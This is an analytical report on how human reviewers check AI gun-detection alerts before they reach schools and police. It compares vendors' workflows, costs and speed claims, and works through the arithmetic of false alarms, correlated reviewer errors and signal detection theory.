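# Human review of AI gun-detection alerts: how it works and how many false alarms it stops

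## How an alert travels from camera to police, and why vendors pay people to check it

Visual gun detection software searches video from a building's existing security cameras and raises an alert when somebody appears to be holding a gun. It can't detect a gun hidden in a backpack or under a coat. Schools are the best-known customers, but hospitals, transit systems and at least one state capitol have also bought it. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* links the technology's rise to the 2018 shooting in Parkland, Florida, which killed 17 people, and lists ZeroEyes, Omnilert and VOLT AI as the main suppliers. Omnilert told Undark that more than 600 schools in 50 districts use its product. ZeroEyes (2026) claims to serve thousands of locations across nearly every US state.

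All three companies offer to have a person review the software's alerts before they reach the police. The software watches the cameras because people are bad at watching screens. David Wrzesinski, safety director of the Robinson school district in Texas and a VOLT customer, told Igbonoba (2025), in *AI in School Security*, that a guard on $30,000 a year will never focus on a camera as steadily as software does. But the software still mistakes harmless things for guns, so the vendors have a person decide whether what it flagged is a gun. It is disputed whether this review removes the software's mistakes or approves some of them.

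### One alert, step by step

The fullest published description of the process comes from ZeroEyes, which is describing its own service. Its software scans the frames from each connected camera and labels each object it picks out as, for example, a dog, a person or a possible gun. As a rule of thumb, according to ZeroEyes' *Frequently Asked Questions*, an object must fill at least 0.1% of the pixels in the frame, in adequate light, to be detected. On a common high-definition camera (1,920 by 1,080 pixels), that is about 2,070 pixels, or a patch roughly 45 pixels on a side, and enlarging the patch adds no detail.

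When the label is "gun", the software draws a green box around the object and sends the marked image, called a flag, to a review center, where people called reviewers check it. ZeroEyes calls its reviewers analysts and recruits them from the military and the police. The company told Undark that the monitors in the room stay blank until a flag arrives and that the staff see no live camera feeds. A reviewer therefore sees each image without having watched the minutes before it.

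ZeroEyes says the reviewer enlarges the image, which can take less than a second, and then either presses a "dispatch" button or marks the flag as a false positive. In a one-page guide, ZeroEyes also tells the reviewer to decide whether the object is a real firearm, judge how the person is behaving, look at the surroundings and the risk to others, and check further camera angles "if available". Where only one camera covers the spot, the reviewer has to decide from that camera's images alone.

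If the reviewer marks the alert as a false positive, nobody outside the review room is notified. If the reviewer presses "dispatch", the customer's designated staff get the alert on their phones and desktop computers. The local 911 center gets it at almost the same time if the site has a link to RapidSOS, a service that feeds data into 911 call centers. One operator then phones the contacts on site to make sure they have seen the alert, while another phones the 911 center. Without RapidSOS, ZeroEyes calls the police dispatcher, who has to rely on a spoken description of what its staff saw.

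The alert includes the camera's location, the time, and the image with the box drawn on it. Officers can use these to get a description of the person and the weapon before they arrive. The review center keeps sending updates until the authorities report that the site is secure.

A forwarded alert is a flag that a reviewer has passed on to the customer, the police or both. Suppose the cameras in a school district produce 100 flags in a month. Three show a real gun. The other 97 show umbrellas, phones and a cordless drill, and are machine false positives, meaning flags on images that contain no gun. The reviewers dismiss 95 flags and forward five. Two of the five show a real gun. The other three are false alarms, meaning forwarded alerts where there was no gun, and their consequences depend heavily on whether they reached only the school office or also the police. The reviewers dismissed the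 flag that showed the third real gun, which is a miss. A fourth gun, which someone carried past a camera without the software flagging it, is also a miss. Precision is the share of alerts at a given stage that show a real gun. It is 3% among the flags (3 of 100) and 40% among the forwarded alerts (2 of 5).

Precision measures the share of alerts that show real guns, so an alert can raise it even when nobody is at risk. Rob Huberty, then chief operating officer of ZeroEyes, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ZeroEyes raises $53 million, employs over 150* that the company's detections included guns that people, including police officers, may have been carrying lawfully. Igbonoba reports that the Robinson district has received alerts for a toy gun at a basketball game and a color guard rifle. These are strictly false alarms, though many principals would want to know about a convincing toy.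 ZeroEyes told Undark that it has identified more than 1,000 guns, fake and real, so a vendor's count of successes can include fake guns that a strict measure of precision would treat as false alarms.

### Who decides, and who already has the picture

ZeroEyes itself decides whether to send an alert to police. It promises that its US-based center reviews every alert before any notification goes out, and once a reviewer presses "dispatch", the customer and the 911 center can be notified at about the same moment. The published procedure has no step at which a principal or district security officer confirms the alert first, so one human decision determines whether a machine false positive reaches a police dispatcher. The FAQ says a verified alert "can be" sent to 911, onsite staff and police, which suggests that customers have some say over who receives alerts, but not that they can check the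 image and cancel an alert before it goes out.

Baltimore County, Maryland, which has used Omnilert since 2023, has a longer chain. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), an article that Newsweek produced with the help of an AI assistant, Omnilert's monitoring staff first review alerts that reach a set threshold and pass those they don't rule out to school security personnel. Trained staff in the district's Department of School Safety then "validate or cancel the alert", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). If they validate it, they notify the county police. If they cancel it, nothing further should happen. The update doesn't mention the vendor's reviewers and describes the alert as going straight from the software to the district's staff, so a parent who read only that notice would think there was one human check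 instead of two.

Two checks are safer than one if the alert is held at each stage, but Baltimore County's alert is not held. Baltimore County Public Schools says that other administrators and staff also receive alerts and cancellations, "for awareness purposes". The state's Inspector General for Education found that 15 people received an October 2025 alert from Kenwood High School. The Baltimore Banner reports that five were from the school system and ten from the county police department. The district had planned to send alerts this widely. In WYPR's *Baltimore County schools roll out new gun detection system this week* (2023), its head of school safety described alerts that would go to administrators, school resource officers (police officers stationed in schools) and the county police.

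In Baltimore County, many people already have the picture when the second check happens, so the check governs only what they are supposed to do with it. The inspector general's office warned that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved, and advised it to reconsider how many people receive them, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. At Kenwood, district staff canceled an alert, but police still handcuffed the student, who had been holding a bag of chips.

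Baltimore County's version is one of several that Omnilert sells. According to Omnilert's *Real-Time Human Verification*, alerts can go to the company's own monitoring service, the customer's security center, a chosen team of staff, or a third-party monitoring firm of the customer's choice. The reviewer gets a full-frame still, a close-up of the suspected gun, a short video clip and a map, and can call the police, lock doors and sound alarms with a tap or a click. In Omnilert's *Verification & Escalation*, the company says it "always keeps a 'human in the loop'", and it also offers to deliver alerts to a customer's security center "verified or unverified". Both can be true, because the human in the loop for an unverified alert is whoever is on duty at the customer's end.

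Omnilert treats this flexibility as a selling point and criticises competitors that allow only their own monitoring, which is how ZeroEyes works. A hospital with guards at their desks all night may well have people who know the building better than a reviewer in another state does. But a small school district's cameras are still running at nine in the evening, after its safety staff have gone home. Under the flexible model, each customer has to judge whether its own staff can review the alerts.

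VOLT AI falls between the two. Its reviewers check alerts "by default" before campus staff hear of them, according to VOLT AI's *AI Gun Detection That Keeps Working After the First Alert*, which implies that customers can choose otherwise. The reviewers work around the world, whereas ZeroEyes insists on US staff. They watch a clip that runs from a few seconds before the event to a few seconds after it, then decide whether to alert school officials or the local authorities. They also have more to look for, because VOLT's software flags fights, falls and trespassers as well as weapons. The company's chief executive, Dmitry Sokolowski, told Igbonoba that VOLT tries to minimize ambiguity for its reviewers so that they can make a "quick, split-second decision".

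Vendors compete on how much a reviewer sees. VOLT AI's *AI Weapon Detection Mistakes* (2025), an article prompted by a ZeroEyes false alarm, criticizes some systems for pushing reviewers into snap decisions on single images. The company has an interest in saying so, but the point is reasonable, because a few seconds of movement can show that a student is raising an instrument to play it, while a still frame may not.

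### Software set to over-report

Gun-detection software gives each candidate object a score, and the people who run it choose how high the score must be to produce a flag. A lower threshold catches more of the guns that are blurred, half hidden or far away, but it also flags more harmless objects, such as umbrellas, for reviewers to check. Better training can reduce both missed guns and false flags, but somebody still has to choose a balance between them for any given version of the software.

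ZeroEyes says in its FAQ, "We optimize for maximizing detection confidence before minimizing false positives", and explains that its analysts will filter the false positives out. "Detection confidence" is ambiguous, but relying on analysts in this way makes sense only if the company accepts more false positives in order to miss fewer guns. According to the FAQ, the number of false positives varies greatly with the amount of human activity in view, so reviewers will have more alerts to check from a crowded corridor than from an empty car park.

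Vendors have a reasonable case for setting the software to flag too much and having people check the results. A missed gun may lead to deaths, while an unnecessary flag takes a reviewer only a moment to dismiss. Reviewers also can't catch a gun the software misses, because their screens stay blank until it flags something. For a given piece of software, the main way to reduce misses is to make it flag more readily, which gives reviewers more false alarms to dismiss.

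The software and its human reviewers are one product. A customer who receives few false alarms from ZeroEyes learns how well the two work together but very little about the software alone, which could be producing many false positives that the customer never sees. Software tuned on the assumption that someone will filter its output is unsuitable for sending alerts directly to a police dispatcher. A customer that takes unverified alerts needs either a stricter detection threshold or its own staff to discard false alarms, and its safety officers would do well to ask which of the two they are getting.

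### What the checking costs

Vendors charge by the camera stream, the feed from one camera. ZeroEyes says on its pricing page that most clients pay less than $60 per stream each month, including human verification. An older ZeroEyes help page put the figure under $50. AWS Marketplace's *ZeroEyes Commercial Platform* lists a price of $600 per unit for twelve months, or $50 a month, plus a one-time platform fee of $7,500. Large buyers may pay far less. Carpenter reports in *Districts contracting with Pennsylvania company qualify for state matching funds* that in 2024 the company told Kansas legislators it would cost $8.5 million a year to cover 25 cameras in each of the state's 1,300 school buildings. That is about $260 per camera a year, and the quote for 50 cameras in each building works out to about $234.

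| Vendor and offer | Price per camera stream per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroEyes, most clients | under $720 | ZeroEyes |
| ZeroEyes, list price | $600, plus $7,500 once | AWS Marketplace |
| ZeroEyes, statewide quote for Kansas, 2024 | about $234 to $260 | Carpenter |
| Omnilert, 2025, before volume discounts | $500 | Igbonoba |
| VOLT AI, Robinson district, 2025 | $385 | Igbonoba |
| VOLT AI, current starting price for schools | $540 | VOLT AI |

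ZeroEyes and VOLT AI include human review in these prices, so its separate cost is hard to determine. The best indication comes from Baltimore County, where the inspector general found, as Matthews reports, that the county allocated $560,000 a year for Omnilert's monitoring service. That is about $5.09 per student, or roughly $3,400 for each of 165 schools. The district reports more than 7,000 cameras and the inspector general 9,500, which puts the cost of monitoring between about $59 and $80 per camera.

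The monitoring fee's share of the total bill is less certain. The Baltimore Banner puts the district's contract with Omnilert at $2.6 million over three years, or about $867,000 a year. If the contract includes the fee, the fee makes up nearly two thirds of it. If the district pays the fee on top, it is about 40% of the combined cost. Either way, human review is a large part of what the district is buying, assuming that "monitoring service" means the reviewers and little else.

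The only figure for Seminole County, Florida, a ZeroEyes customer, is a total. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that the county's subscription cost $250,000, according to public records. VOLT AI, a ZeroEyes rival, describes that as an annual figure.

These sums look small compared with the cost of the alternatives, as vendors point out to buyers. WYPR reported that Baltimore County considered metal detectors and found that contracts cost about $132,000 per entrance. The $2.7 million that the school board approved for Omnilert in August 2023 would have covered about 20 entrances.

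Review is affordable because customers share it. Staffing one reviewer position day and night takes 8,760 hours of work a year, or a little over four full-time employees before holidays and sickness. ZeroEyes uses $70,000 a year as the cost of a security officer. If a reviewer costs about the same, one position comes to roughly $295,000 a year, more than Seminole County's entire subscription. No ordinary school district would pay that to have someone wait for a flag. A vendor can spread the cost over thousands of cameras in many states because reviewers look only at flags, not live video. The cost then grows with the number of flags, and the loose threshold adds to it because every machine false positive takes up some of a paid reviewer's time.

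The vendors have built very different organisations to cover that cost. By mid-2024 ZeroEyes had raised more than $100 million in equity and debt, including a new $53 million round, and had hired more than 150 people, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. It ran one review center at its headquarters in Conshohocken, outside Philadelphia, and another in Hawaii. The company has since announced that it doubled the size of its operations center during 2025. In July 2026 ZeroEyes (2026) announced a planned investment of $10 million, part of it for the Conshohocken center, and committed to hiring more than 100 veterans. Those jobs are for engineers, program managers and AI specialists, and the announcement gives no number for new reviewers.

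Omnilert is much smaller, with about 20 to 30 employees according to an undated comparison by IPVM, a trade publication on security equipment. It advertises three monitoring centers in the United States, plus international options, and describes the service as "backed by an industry leader", which it does not name. Staffing three centers around the clock with one person in each would take at least a dozen people, so an outside monitoring company most likely supplies most of the reviewers. ZeroEyes seems to be referring to such arrangements when it calls its own center the only fully in-house one in the industry.

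Jay Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, doubted in 2022 that vendors would keep paying for human review. In *Are Gun Detectors the Answer to Mass Shootings?*, he called ZeroEyes' reviewers helpful but no guarantee against errors. He predicted that if AI gun detection caught on, the company or its competitors would probably "discard the expensive and complicated element of human review". He saw gun detection as part of a wider trend in which machine vision replaces human watchers because it is cheaper, and a business built on that saving has a reason to cut its remaining reviewers too.

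No vendor appears to have answered him directly, but ZeroEyes' actions since then suggest the opposite. It enlarged its center, built its marketing around the veterans who work there, and tried to have human review written into law. In 2024 it lobbied for a Kansas bill that would have reserved state matching funds for vendors that met eight conditions, including having an operations center staffed by "highly trained analysts". A competitor told Carpenter that four of the conditions shut out every company except ZeroEyes, and Mark Franken of Omnilert complained of a campaign against open competition. The governors of Kansas and Missouri vetoed the measures that would have paid for ZeroEyes' system. ZeroEyes has already paid for its review center, so a legal requirement to have one would give it an advantage over cheaper rivals. That advantage is a better reason to expect the company to keep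 its reviewers than any promise on its website.

The same incentive does not apply to its competitors. Omnilert will send alerts that none of its reviewers has seen, and VOLT AI describes its check as a default. Neither company has dropped review, as Stanley feared vendors would, but a school district can already buy gun detection in which nobody at the vendor checks the image.

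## What a second check can and cannot do: the arithmetic

Gun-detection software and the people who review its flags work as two filters in series. Two numbers describe each filter: the share of real guns it lets through and the share of harmless objects it lets through. Suppose that G images of guns and H harmless images arrive at a filter that passes a share s of the guns and a share f of the harmless images. The precision of what comes out is:

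precision = (G × s) ÷ (G × s + H × f)

The reviewer receives the images that the software flags, so the same formula gives the precision after each stage. If H is thousands of times larger than G, a stage with even a very small f passes more harmless objects than guns.

### Three billion images a day

ZeroEyes says its software analyzes over 36,000 images per second, or about 3.1 billion a day. Intel's *Automated Optical AI Firearm Detection*, a leaflet promoting the product, gives a consistent figure of over three billion. Even if the software wrongly flagged only one image in ten million, a hypothetical rate, it would produce about 300 wrong flags a day.

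Real guns are far rarer than that. ZeroEyes has counted about 1,000 in its history. Even if all of them had appeared in a single year, that would be fewer than three a day, and about 99% of the software's flags would be false.

Counting by image exaggerates the number of separate mistakes. An umbrella stays in view for many frames, and software that mistakes it for a gun once will probably do so again, so 300 wrong flags might come from a few dozen objects. But real guns also appear in many frames, so grouping the frames by object would leave the imbalance roughly unchanged.

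### One reviewer

In an invented example, the software produces 10,000 flags over about a month, and 5 of them show real guns, so precision before review is 0.05%. A reviewer forwards 95% of the flags that show guns and 4% of the rest. On average, the reviewer forwards 4.75 flags that show guns and 400 that show harmless objects, so about 1% of the roughly 405 forwarded alerts are real.

This reviewer has removed 96% of the software's mistakes. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure even if about 99 of every 100 alerts that reached its customers were false alarms. The share of flags filtered out is therefore a very poor guide to whether to believe an alert that gets through.

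If the reviewer still passes 95% of the guns but only 0.1% of the rest, about 15 alerts go forward, and roughly a third are real. Removing 99.9% of the mistakes instead of 96% cuts the number of false alarms by a factor of 40, though the improvement would look small in an advertisement. For half of the forwarded alerts to be real, the reviewer could pass no more than about one harmless object in 2,100.

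Precision also depends on how many guns are among the flags. If the 10,000 flags included 50 guns instead of 5, the reviewer who passes 4% of harmless objects would reach a precision of about 11% with no change in skill. A vendor's precision at a busy transit system therefore can't be carried over to a quiet primary school.

A ZeroEyes representative told Vision Systems Design, in *PA transit authority to deploy AI gun detection system*, that the company's review center makes sure "zero false alarms ever reach the end customer". If the software wrongly flagged 300 objects a day, reviewers would see about 110,000 harmless objects a year. They would have to forward fewer than one in 110,000 to expect less than one false alarm a year. If they forwarded 0.1%, customers would receive about 110.

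### A second reviewer

Suppose a vendor adds a second reviewer, who also passes 95% of guns and 4% of harmless objects, and forwards an alert only when both reviewers approve it. Baltimore County's system, in which vendor staff and then district staff review alerts, is meant to work in a similar way. If the two reviewers make mistakes independently, their pass rates multiply, as in the general formula in Balayla (2020), *Derivation of Generalized Equations for the Predictive Value of Sequential Screening Tests*. Together they pass about 90% of the guns and 0.16% of the harmless objects. The vendor then forwards alerts for about 4.5 guns and 16 harmless objects, and precision rises to about 22%.

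The downside is that the reviewers now miss about 10% of the flagged guns, twice as many as with one reviewer. Adding another reviewer who can dismiss alerts can only increase the misses, because that person can't recover a gun that someone else has already dismissed.

How much a second reviewer improves precision depends on how independent the two reviewers' errors are. If the same images fool both reviewers, the second one approves all 400 of the harmless objects that the first approved, and precision stays near 1%. Most pairs will fall between full independence and complete overlap. If each reviewer approves a share f of harmless objects, and r is the correlation between their decisions (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), the share that both approve is f² + r × f × (1 − f). The same formula works for guns, with each reviewer's approval rate for guns in place of f.

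| Correlation between the two reviewers | Guns forwarded, of 5 | Harmless objects forwarded, of 9,995 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4.51 | 16 | 22% |
| 0.15 | 4.55 | 74 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 4.63 | 208 | 2% |
| 1 (identical) | 4.75 | 400 | 1% |

Even a weak correlation of 0.15 removes about three quarters of the gain. When f is small, two independent reviewers almost never make the same mistake, so a modest tendency to be fooled by the same pictures is enough to account for most of the false alarms that get past both.

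*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* gives a medical example, a stool test for colorectal cancer that patients took twice. Among 1,299 people without cancer, the first test was wrongly positive for 129. The review reports a correlation of 0.479 between the two results, which implies that about half of the 129 tested positive again. If the errors had been independent, about one in ten would have. Someone who has blood in their stool for a harmless reason may well have it again the following month, and repeating the test does not identify the cause.

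### Why the same image fools both

Both checks in a gun-detection service usually use the same picture, in which the object may be only about 45 pixels across. If a cordless drill and a pistol look alike at that size, a second reviewer won't be able to tell them apart either, because the image lacks the necessary detail. Another camera angle or a few seconds of video is a better second check than another person looking at the same still, because it adds information that the software may not have used.

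The reviewer's job is also harder than it sounds, because reviewers see only what the software has flagged. If the software wrongly flags one harmless object in ten million, reviewers see the one that looked most like a gun to the software. A person who would never mistake an ordinary umbrella for a rifle may mistake the one in a million that is black, slim and held at the shoulder. The reviewer's 4% in the invented example is a rate for objects like these, and the same person would do much better on random photographs.

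Better software could increase the share of false alarms that reviewers wrongly confirm, even as the total number of false alarms falls. ZeroEyes describes a "continuous improvement loop" in which people study false positives and true positives and use them to refine the system. If it works, the easy mistakes disappear and reviewers are left with harder ones. The loop might also train the software to repeat reviewers' errors, if objects they wrongly confirm go into the training data as guns. This is a guess about the design, since ZeroEyes doesn't say how it catches such labels.

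Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the standard result that when one party writes software and another checks it, the chance that both fail is the product of their average failure rates plus a covariance, which is positive when the same cases are hard for both. He cites Knight and Leveson, who tested 27 programs that people had written independently to one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

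A human reviewer may still catch some of the software's mistakes. Ghanem expects people and software to share fewer mistakes than two similar programs do, because they learned in different ways. A breast-screening study gives him some support. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared an AI tool with radiologists on 3,183 exams. AuntMinnie's *False-positive DBT findings differ between AI, radiologists* reports that 233 exams were false positives for the AI alone, 237 for the radiologists alone and 71 for both. Among the false positives, the AI most often flagged benign calcium deposits, while the radiologists most often flagged masses.

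If those errors had been independent, the AI and the radiologists would both have been wrong on about 29 exams. The actual overlap was about two and a half times as large. The radiologists were wrong on 23% of the exams that the AI got wrong and on about 8% of the others, which gives a correlation of about 0.15, the value in the second row of the table. Hall (2025), in *What a DBT Screening Study Reveals About False Positives*, adds that both flagged the same finding in only 46 of the 71 exams. Some of the overlap therefore came from patients whose exams were hard to read in general, rather than from a single misleading spot.

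A human check on a machine can thus be partly independent, which is better than the worst case but well short of the ideal. The radiologists also had an advantage over gun-detection reviewers, because they read the scans without the AI's marks. Ghanem argues that a person who sees the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it. A ZeroEyes reviewer sees each image with a green box already drawn around the object.

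Few customers could find out how often the AI and its human reviewer fail on the same case. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on doctors who work with AI, finds that even the reporting standards for clinical AI do not appear to require developers to disclose the equivalent figure. A school district would have to ask its vendor for it.

### Skill and threshold

A reviewer can reduce false alarms by getting better at telling guns from other things, or by demanding more certainty before forwarding an alert. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions based on uncertain evidence, separates the two. Sorkin and Woods (1985) applied it in *Systems with Human Monitors* to automatic alarms that a person then checks, such as those in cockpits and power-plant control rooms.

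The theory assumes that each image gives the reviewer an impression of how gun-like it is, which can be placed on a scale. Impressions from harmless objects scatter around a low average and those from guns around a higher one, and the two ranges overlap. The distance between the averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime") and measures how well the reviewer can tell guns from harmless objects. The threshold is the point on the scale above which the reviewer forwards the image. For a given d′, raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, as it does with the software's threshold.

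In the invented example, pass rates of 95% for guns and 4% for harmless objects correspond to a d′ of about 3.4, and rates of 95% and 0.1% to about 4.7. The reviewer who passes only 0.1% of harmless objects is therefore much better at telling them from guns, and the other reviewer couldn't match that by being stricter. If the 4% reviewer raised the threshold until only 0.1% of harmless objects got through, the pass rate for guns would fall to about 62%. Precision would be about 24%, but 38% of the flagged guns would be rejected. Two independent reviewers at the original threshold would reach almost the same precision and reject only 10% of the guns. This is the best argument for a second check, if the vendor can make it independent.

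The right place for the threshold depends on how rare guns are and on what each mistake costs. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard formula:

best threshold = (odds against a gun) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The reviewer's threshold is how many times more likely a gun must be than a harmless object to produce an image before the reviewer should forward it. In the invented example, the odds against a gun are 1,999 to 1. If the distributions are bell-shaped, as the theory usually assumes, the 4% reviewer's threshold is about 1.2. That is the best choice for someone who considers a miss about 1,700 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss were only 100 times as bad, the threshold should rise to 20. The reviewer would then forward 79% of the guns and 0.5% of the harmless objects, and about 7%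 of the forwarded alerts would be real.

A reviewer may have low precision because they deliberately judged that missing one school shooting is worse than raising hundreds of unnecessary alarms, so low precision alone doesn't show carelessness. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a checker with no limit on false alarms and no penalty for them could detect every error by rejecting everything. The equivalent in gun detection is to forward every flag, which guarantees that no reviewer dismisses a gun but makes the reviewer pointless.

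Meyer and Kuchar assume that the reviewer and the system as a whole stand to gain and lose the same things, which is doubtful here. A reviewer who dismisses a real gun may share the blame for deaths, while the lockdown after a false alarm happens at a school that may be several states away. But a vendor whose customers are tired of false alarms stands to lose contracts. Neither pressure has much to do with the harm a false alarm does to the student whom the police stop.

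Meyer and Kuchar also cite experiments over several decades in which observers adjusted their thresholds too little for how often targets appeared, a pattern known as "sluggish beta". Reviewers who had trained on sets full of guns might therefore still be too ready to confirm a gun when only 5 flags in 10,000 show one. However, people also tend to miss more targets when targets are rare.

Time pressure can lower d′, because a reviewer who has to decide within a few seconds may not get to the second camera. It can also move the threshold, because a reviewer who runs out of time has to fall back on a default, and one who fears a miss most will forward the image. Ghanem also cites evidence that images altered by researchers to fool software influenced people, but only under severe time limits and much less than they influenced other software. Haste may therefore make human mistakes more like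 the software's.

Adding a person doesn't always improve detection, even when they aren't rushed. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best d′ that an alert and a person can reach together. When each has a d′ of 1, the pair can reach about 1.3. When the alert has a d′ of 2 and the person 1, the pair can reach only 2.06, and if the person gives the alert too little weight, the pair does worse than the alert alone. They modelled a person who also watches when no alert sounds, so the numbers don't transfer directly to a reviewer who sees only flags, but such a reviewer can still make a better detector's results worse. If software ever became much better than people at reading a 45-pixel patch, the harm from real guns that reviewers dismissed might outweigh the benefit of the false alarms they stopped.

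### How much a confirmation should change anyone's mind

A principal or police dispatcher needs to know how much a reviewer's confirmation raises the odds that an alert shows a gun. The confirmation multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio. This ratio is the share of alerts the reviewer confirms when the object is a gun, divided by the share confirmed when the object is harmless.

The 4% reviewer has a ratio of 95 ÷ 4, or about 24, so review lowers the odds against a gun from 1,999 to 1 to about 84 to 1, which is the 1% found earlier. The 0.1% reviewer has a ratio of 950, which lowers the odds to about 2 to 1 against. A second reviewer who makes independent mistakes lowers the odds by another factor of 24, but at a correlation of 0.15 the factor is only about 5. If the second reviewer is fooled by exactly the same images, the factor is 1, and the extra approval leaves the odds unchanged.

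The same confirmation justifies much more confidence when there is already other evidence of a gun. If a caller has reported a man with a rifle at the school, and the dispatcher considers the flag as likely to be right as wrong, a ratio of 24 raises the probability of a gun to 96%. The probability is lower for a lone alert on an ordinary afternoon, even if the message on the screen is identical.

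Measured likelihood ratios can be very low on hard cases. *From Alarms to Probabilities* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an inspector who checked alarms on a compressor production line. The inspector was given 50 unlabelled recordings, chosen to be difficult, half of them from machines with deliberately planted faults. Excluding the cases the inspector called undecidable, the inspector correctly rejected 19 of 21 faulty machines but also rejected 11 of 19 sound ones. The likelihood ratio is about 1.6, so a rejection on such cases was very weak evidence of a fault, even though the inspector caught 90% of the faulty machines.

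A gun-detection vendor could run the same kind of test by mixing images of known guns and known harmless objects into its reviewers' ordinary work. Records of forwarded alerts aren't a substitute, because they show how many of those alerts were false but not how many guns the reviewers dismissed. Without knowing how often reviewers forward real guns and how often they forward harmless objects, a dispatcher who reads "human-verified" knows that the review has made a gun more likely, but not whether by a factor of 2 or 1,000.

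The label is most misleading when the reviewer has relied on the software. A reviewer who approves whatever is inside the green box passes guns and harmless objects at the same rate, so the approval has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence. A dispatcher who treats that approval as a second opinion counts the software's detection twice, and a false alarm gains credibility as a result.

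## What vendors say about speed and errors

ZeroEyes and Omnilert say a great deal on web pages, in press releases and in bids for public contracts about how fast their reviewers work and how few mistakes get past them. Neither company appears to publish how often its reviewers forward real guns or how often they forward harmless objects. The published claims are all sales material, but their exact wording matters because it shows how much a company is willing to promise. ZeroEyes promised less in its June 2026 press releases than in its April ones.

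### When the clock starts and stops

ZeroEyes' best-known figure is three to five seconds, which the company has used for at least two different intervals. On its operations page, in a copy from September 7, 2025, ZeroEyes advertised "verification to notification in as little as 3–5 seconds", which covers only the time after the reviewer has decided. On a technology page from February 2026, it also measured the time from "once a threat is verified". But in a press release of April 23, 2026 about High Tech High, a charter school network in San Diego County, ZeroEyes (2026) said that alerts go out "as quickly as 3 to 5 seconds from detection". A download page for ZeroEyes' *Trusted by Design*, in a copy from the same month, also gives three to five seconds as the total time for detection, human verification and the alert to first responders.

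If the clock starts at the reviewer's decision, the review could take half a minute without affecting the figure, but if it starts at the software's flag, the reviewer has hardly any time. A ZeroEyes handout for Iowa legislators shows the steps on a timeline, apparently with detection at one second, verification at two and the alert at three to five. That leaves about a second for review, which fits the company's claim that an operator can enlarge the image to see whether it shows a gun "in under one second", though it is unclear whether that second covers the decision or only the enlargement.

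A second is too short for the full check in ZeroEyes' guide for reviewers, which includes looking at other camera angles. The three-to-five-second alerts are therefore probably the ones in which the first image plainly shows a gun. The company made a looser promise in its *Supplier Response* (2023), a bid to Education Service Center Region 13, which runs a purchasing cooperative for schools in Texas. It said that vetted detections reach the client less than ten seconds after the software's first detection. This claim is easier to believe, and it is more useful to a buyer because it states when the interval starts and ends and sets an upper limit.

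These times end when the alert is sent or arrives, so they don't include the time it takes somebody to read it. Where officers lack the app and the 911 center lacks the RapidSOS link, the police learn of the gun from a phone call, which takes longer than five seconds. ZeroEyes also says in its FAQ that customers' networks are often the limiting factor, and that weak Wi-Fi or mobile coverage may delay alerts.

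Omnilert has quoted a time that ends even earlier, before human review begins. In a July 2024 copy of *Professional Monitoring*, the company promised alerts "within seconds of detection", but these alerts go to whoever will verify them.

IntelliSee, a small Iowa company whose software looks for spills and falls as well as guns, defines its interval most clearly, as the time between a reviewer receiving an alert and responding to it. Its bid to the State of Iowa, *Gun & Incident Detection Software Response and Technical Proposal File*, gives this time as 2 to 10 seconds in one place and 2 to 5 in another. Even 2 seconds is twice what ZeroEyes' timeline seems to allow.

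| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Claimed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroEyes, bid, July 2023 | software detects a gun | client has the alert | under 10 seconds |
| ZeroEyes, operations page, September 2025 | reviewer verifies | notification | as little as 3–5 seconds |
| ZeroEyes, press release, April 2026 | software detects a gun | alert goes to police and school | as quickly as 3–5 seconds |
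| Omnilert, monitoring page, July 2024 | software detects a gun | reviewer has the alert | "within seconds" |
| IntelliSee, bid to Iowa | reviewer has the alert | reviewer responds | 2–5 or 2–10 seconds |

Apart from the ten-second promise, ZeroEyes' figures are best cases. "As fast as three seconds" is true if a single alert took three seconds, however long the others took. A school would learn much more from the time within which 95% of alerts arrived, and a company that timestamps its alerts should be able to calculate it.

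By June 2026 ZeroEyes had dropped "3 to 5 seconds" from at least some of its publicity. The April 23 release used the phrase in both the main text and the standard company description at the end. A June 16 release about a school district in Illinois used "often in a matter of seconds" in both places (ZeroEyes, 2026). On April 9, ZeroEyes' *Iowa Funding*, a page for school buyers, said the company could notify first responders "within seconds". By June 30 ZeroEyes had changed this to "often in a matter of seconds". An older page, ZeroEyes' *What Should You Expect from Our Gun Detection Technology*, still advertised alerts in as little as 3–5 seconds on July 21.

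ZeroEyes does not appear to have explained the new wording. Saying "often" is more candid than giving a best case, since it implies that some alerts take longer. But the new claim is almost impossible to prove wrong, because even fifty seconds counts as a matter of seconds.

### Nobody has timed the whole chain in public

None of these times is measured from when a person draws a gun in front of a camera, which is the moment that matters to the people in the building. The software may take a long time to recognize the gun, or may never recognize it.

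Omnilert's software missed guns and was slow to send alerts when a school district, EUSD, tested it in August 2022 by having officers walk past the district's cameras with weapons drawn. EUSD's *Omnilert Gun Detection Test Performed 08/31/2022* reports that one parking-lot camera produced no detections, although an officer held up a gun well within the advertised range. A second camera produced two while an officer walked around with a rifle for "a significant amount of time". At the district office, an older camera produced three detections, and the alerts "came slowly". Some of these problems were due to the test conditions, since it began at six in the morning in poor light and one lobby camera had a bad view of the entrance. Omnilert may also have improved its software in the four years since. The tester recorded no times, and because the officers were all carrying guns, the test couldn't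 produce a false-alarm rate.

Most customers have published less than that. There appears to be no public independent test that timed the process from visible gun to police notification. ZeroEyes claims in a handout for Iowa legislators that 911 dispatch response times fell by 50% on average during customers' active shooter drills. The handout doesn't give the number of drills or the response times, so the saving could have been ten seconds or two minutes. People in a drill also usually know to expect a gun.

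### "Ensures zero" and "minimizes"

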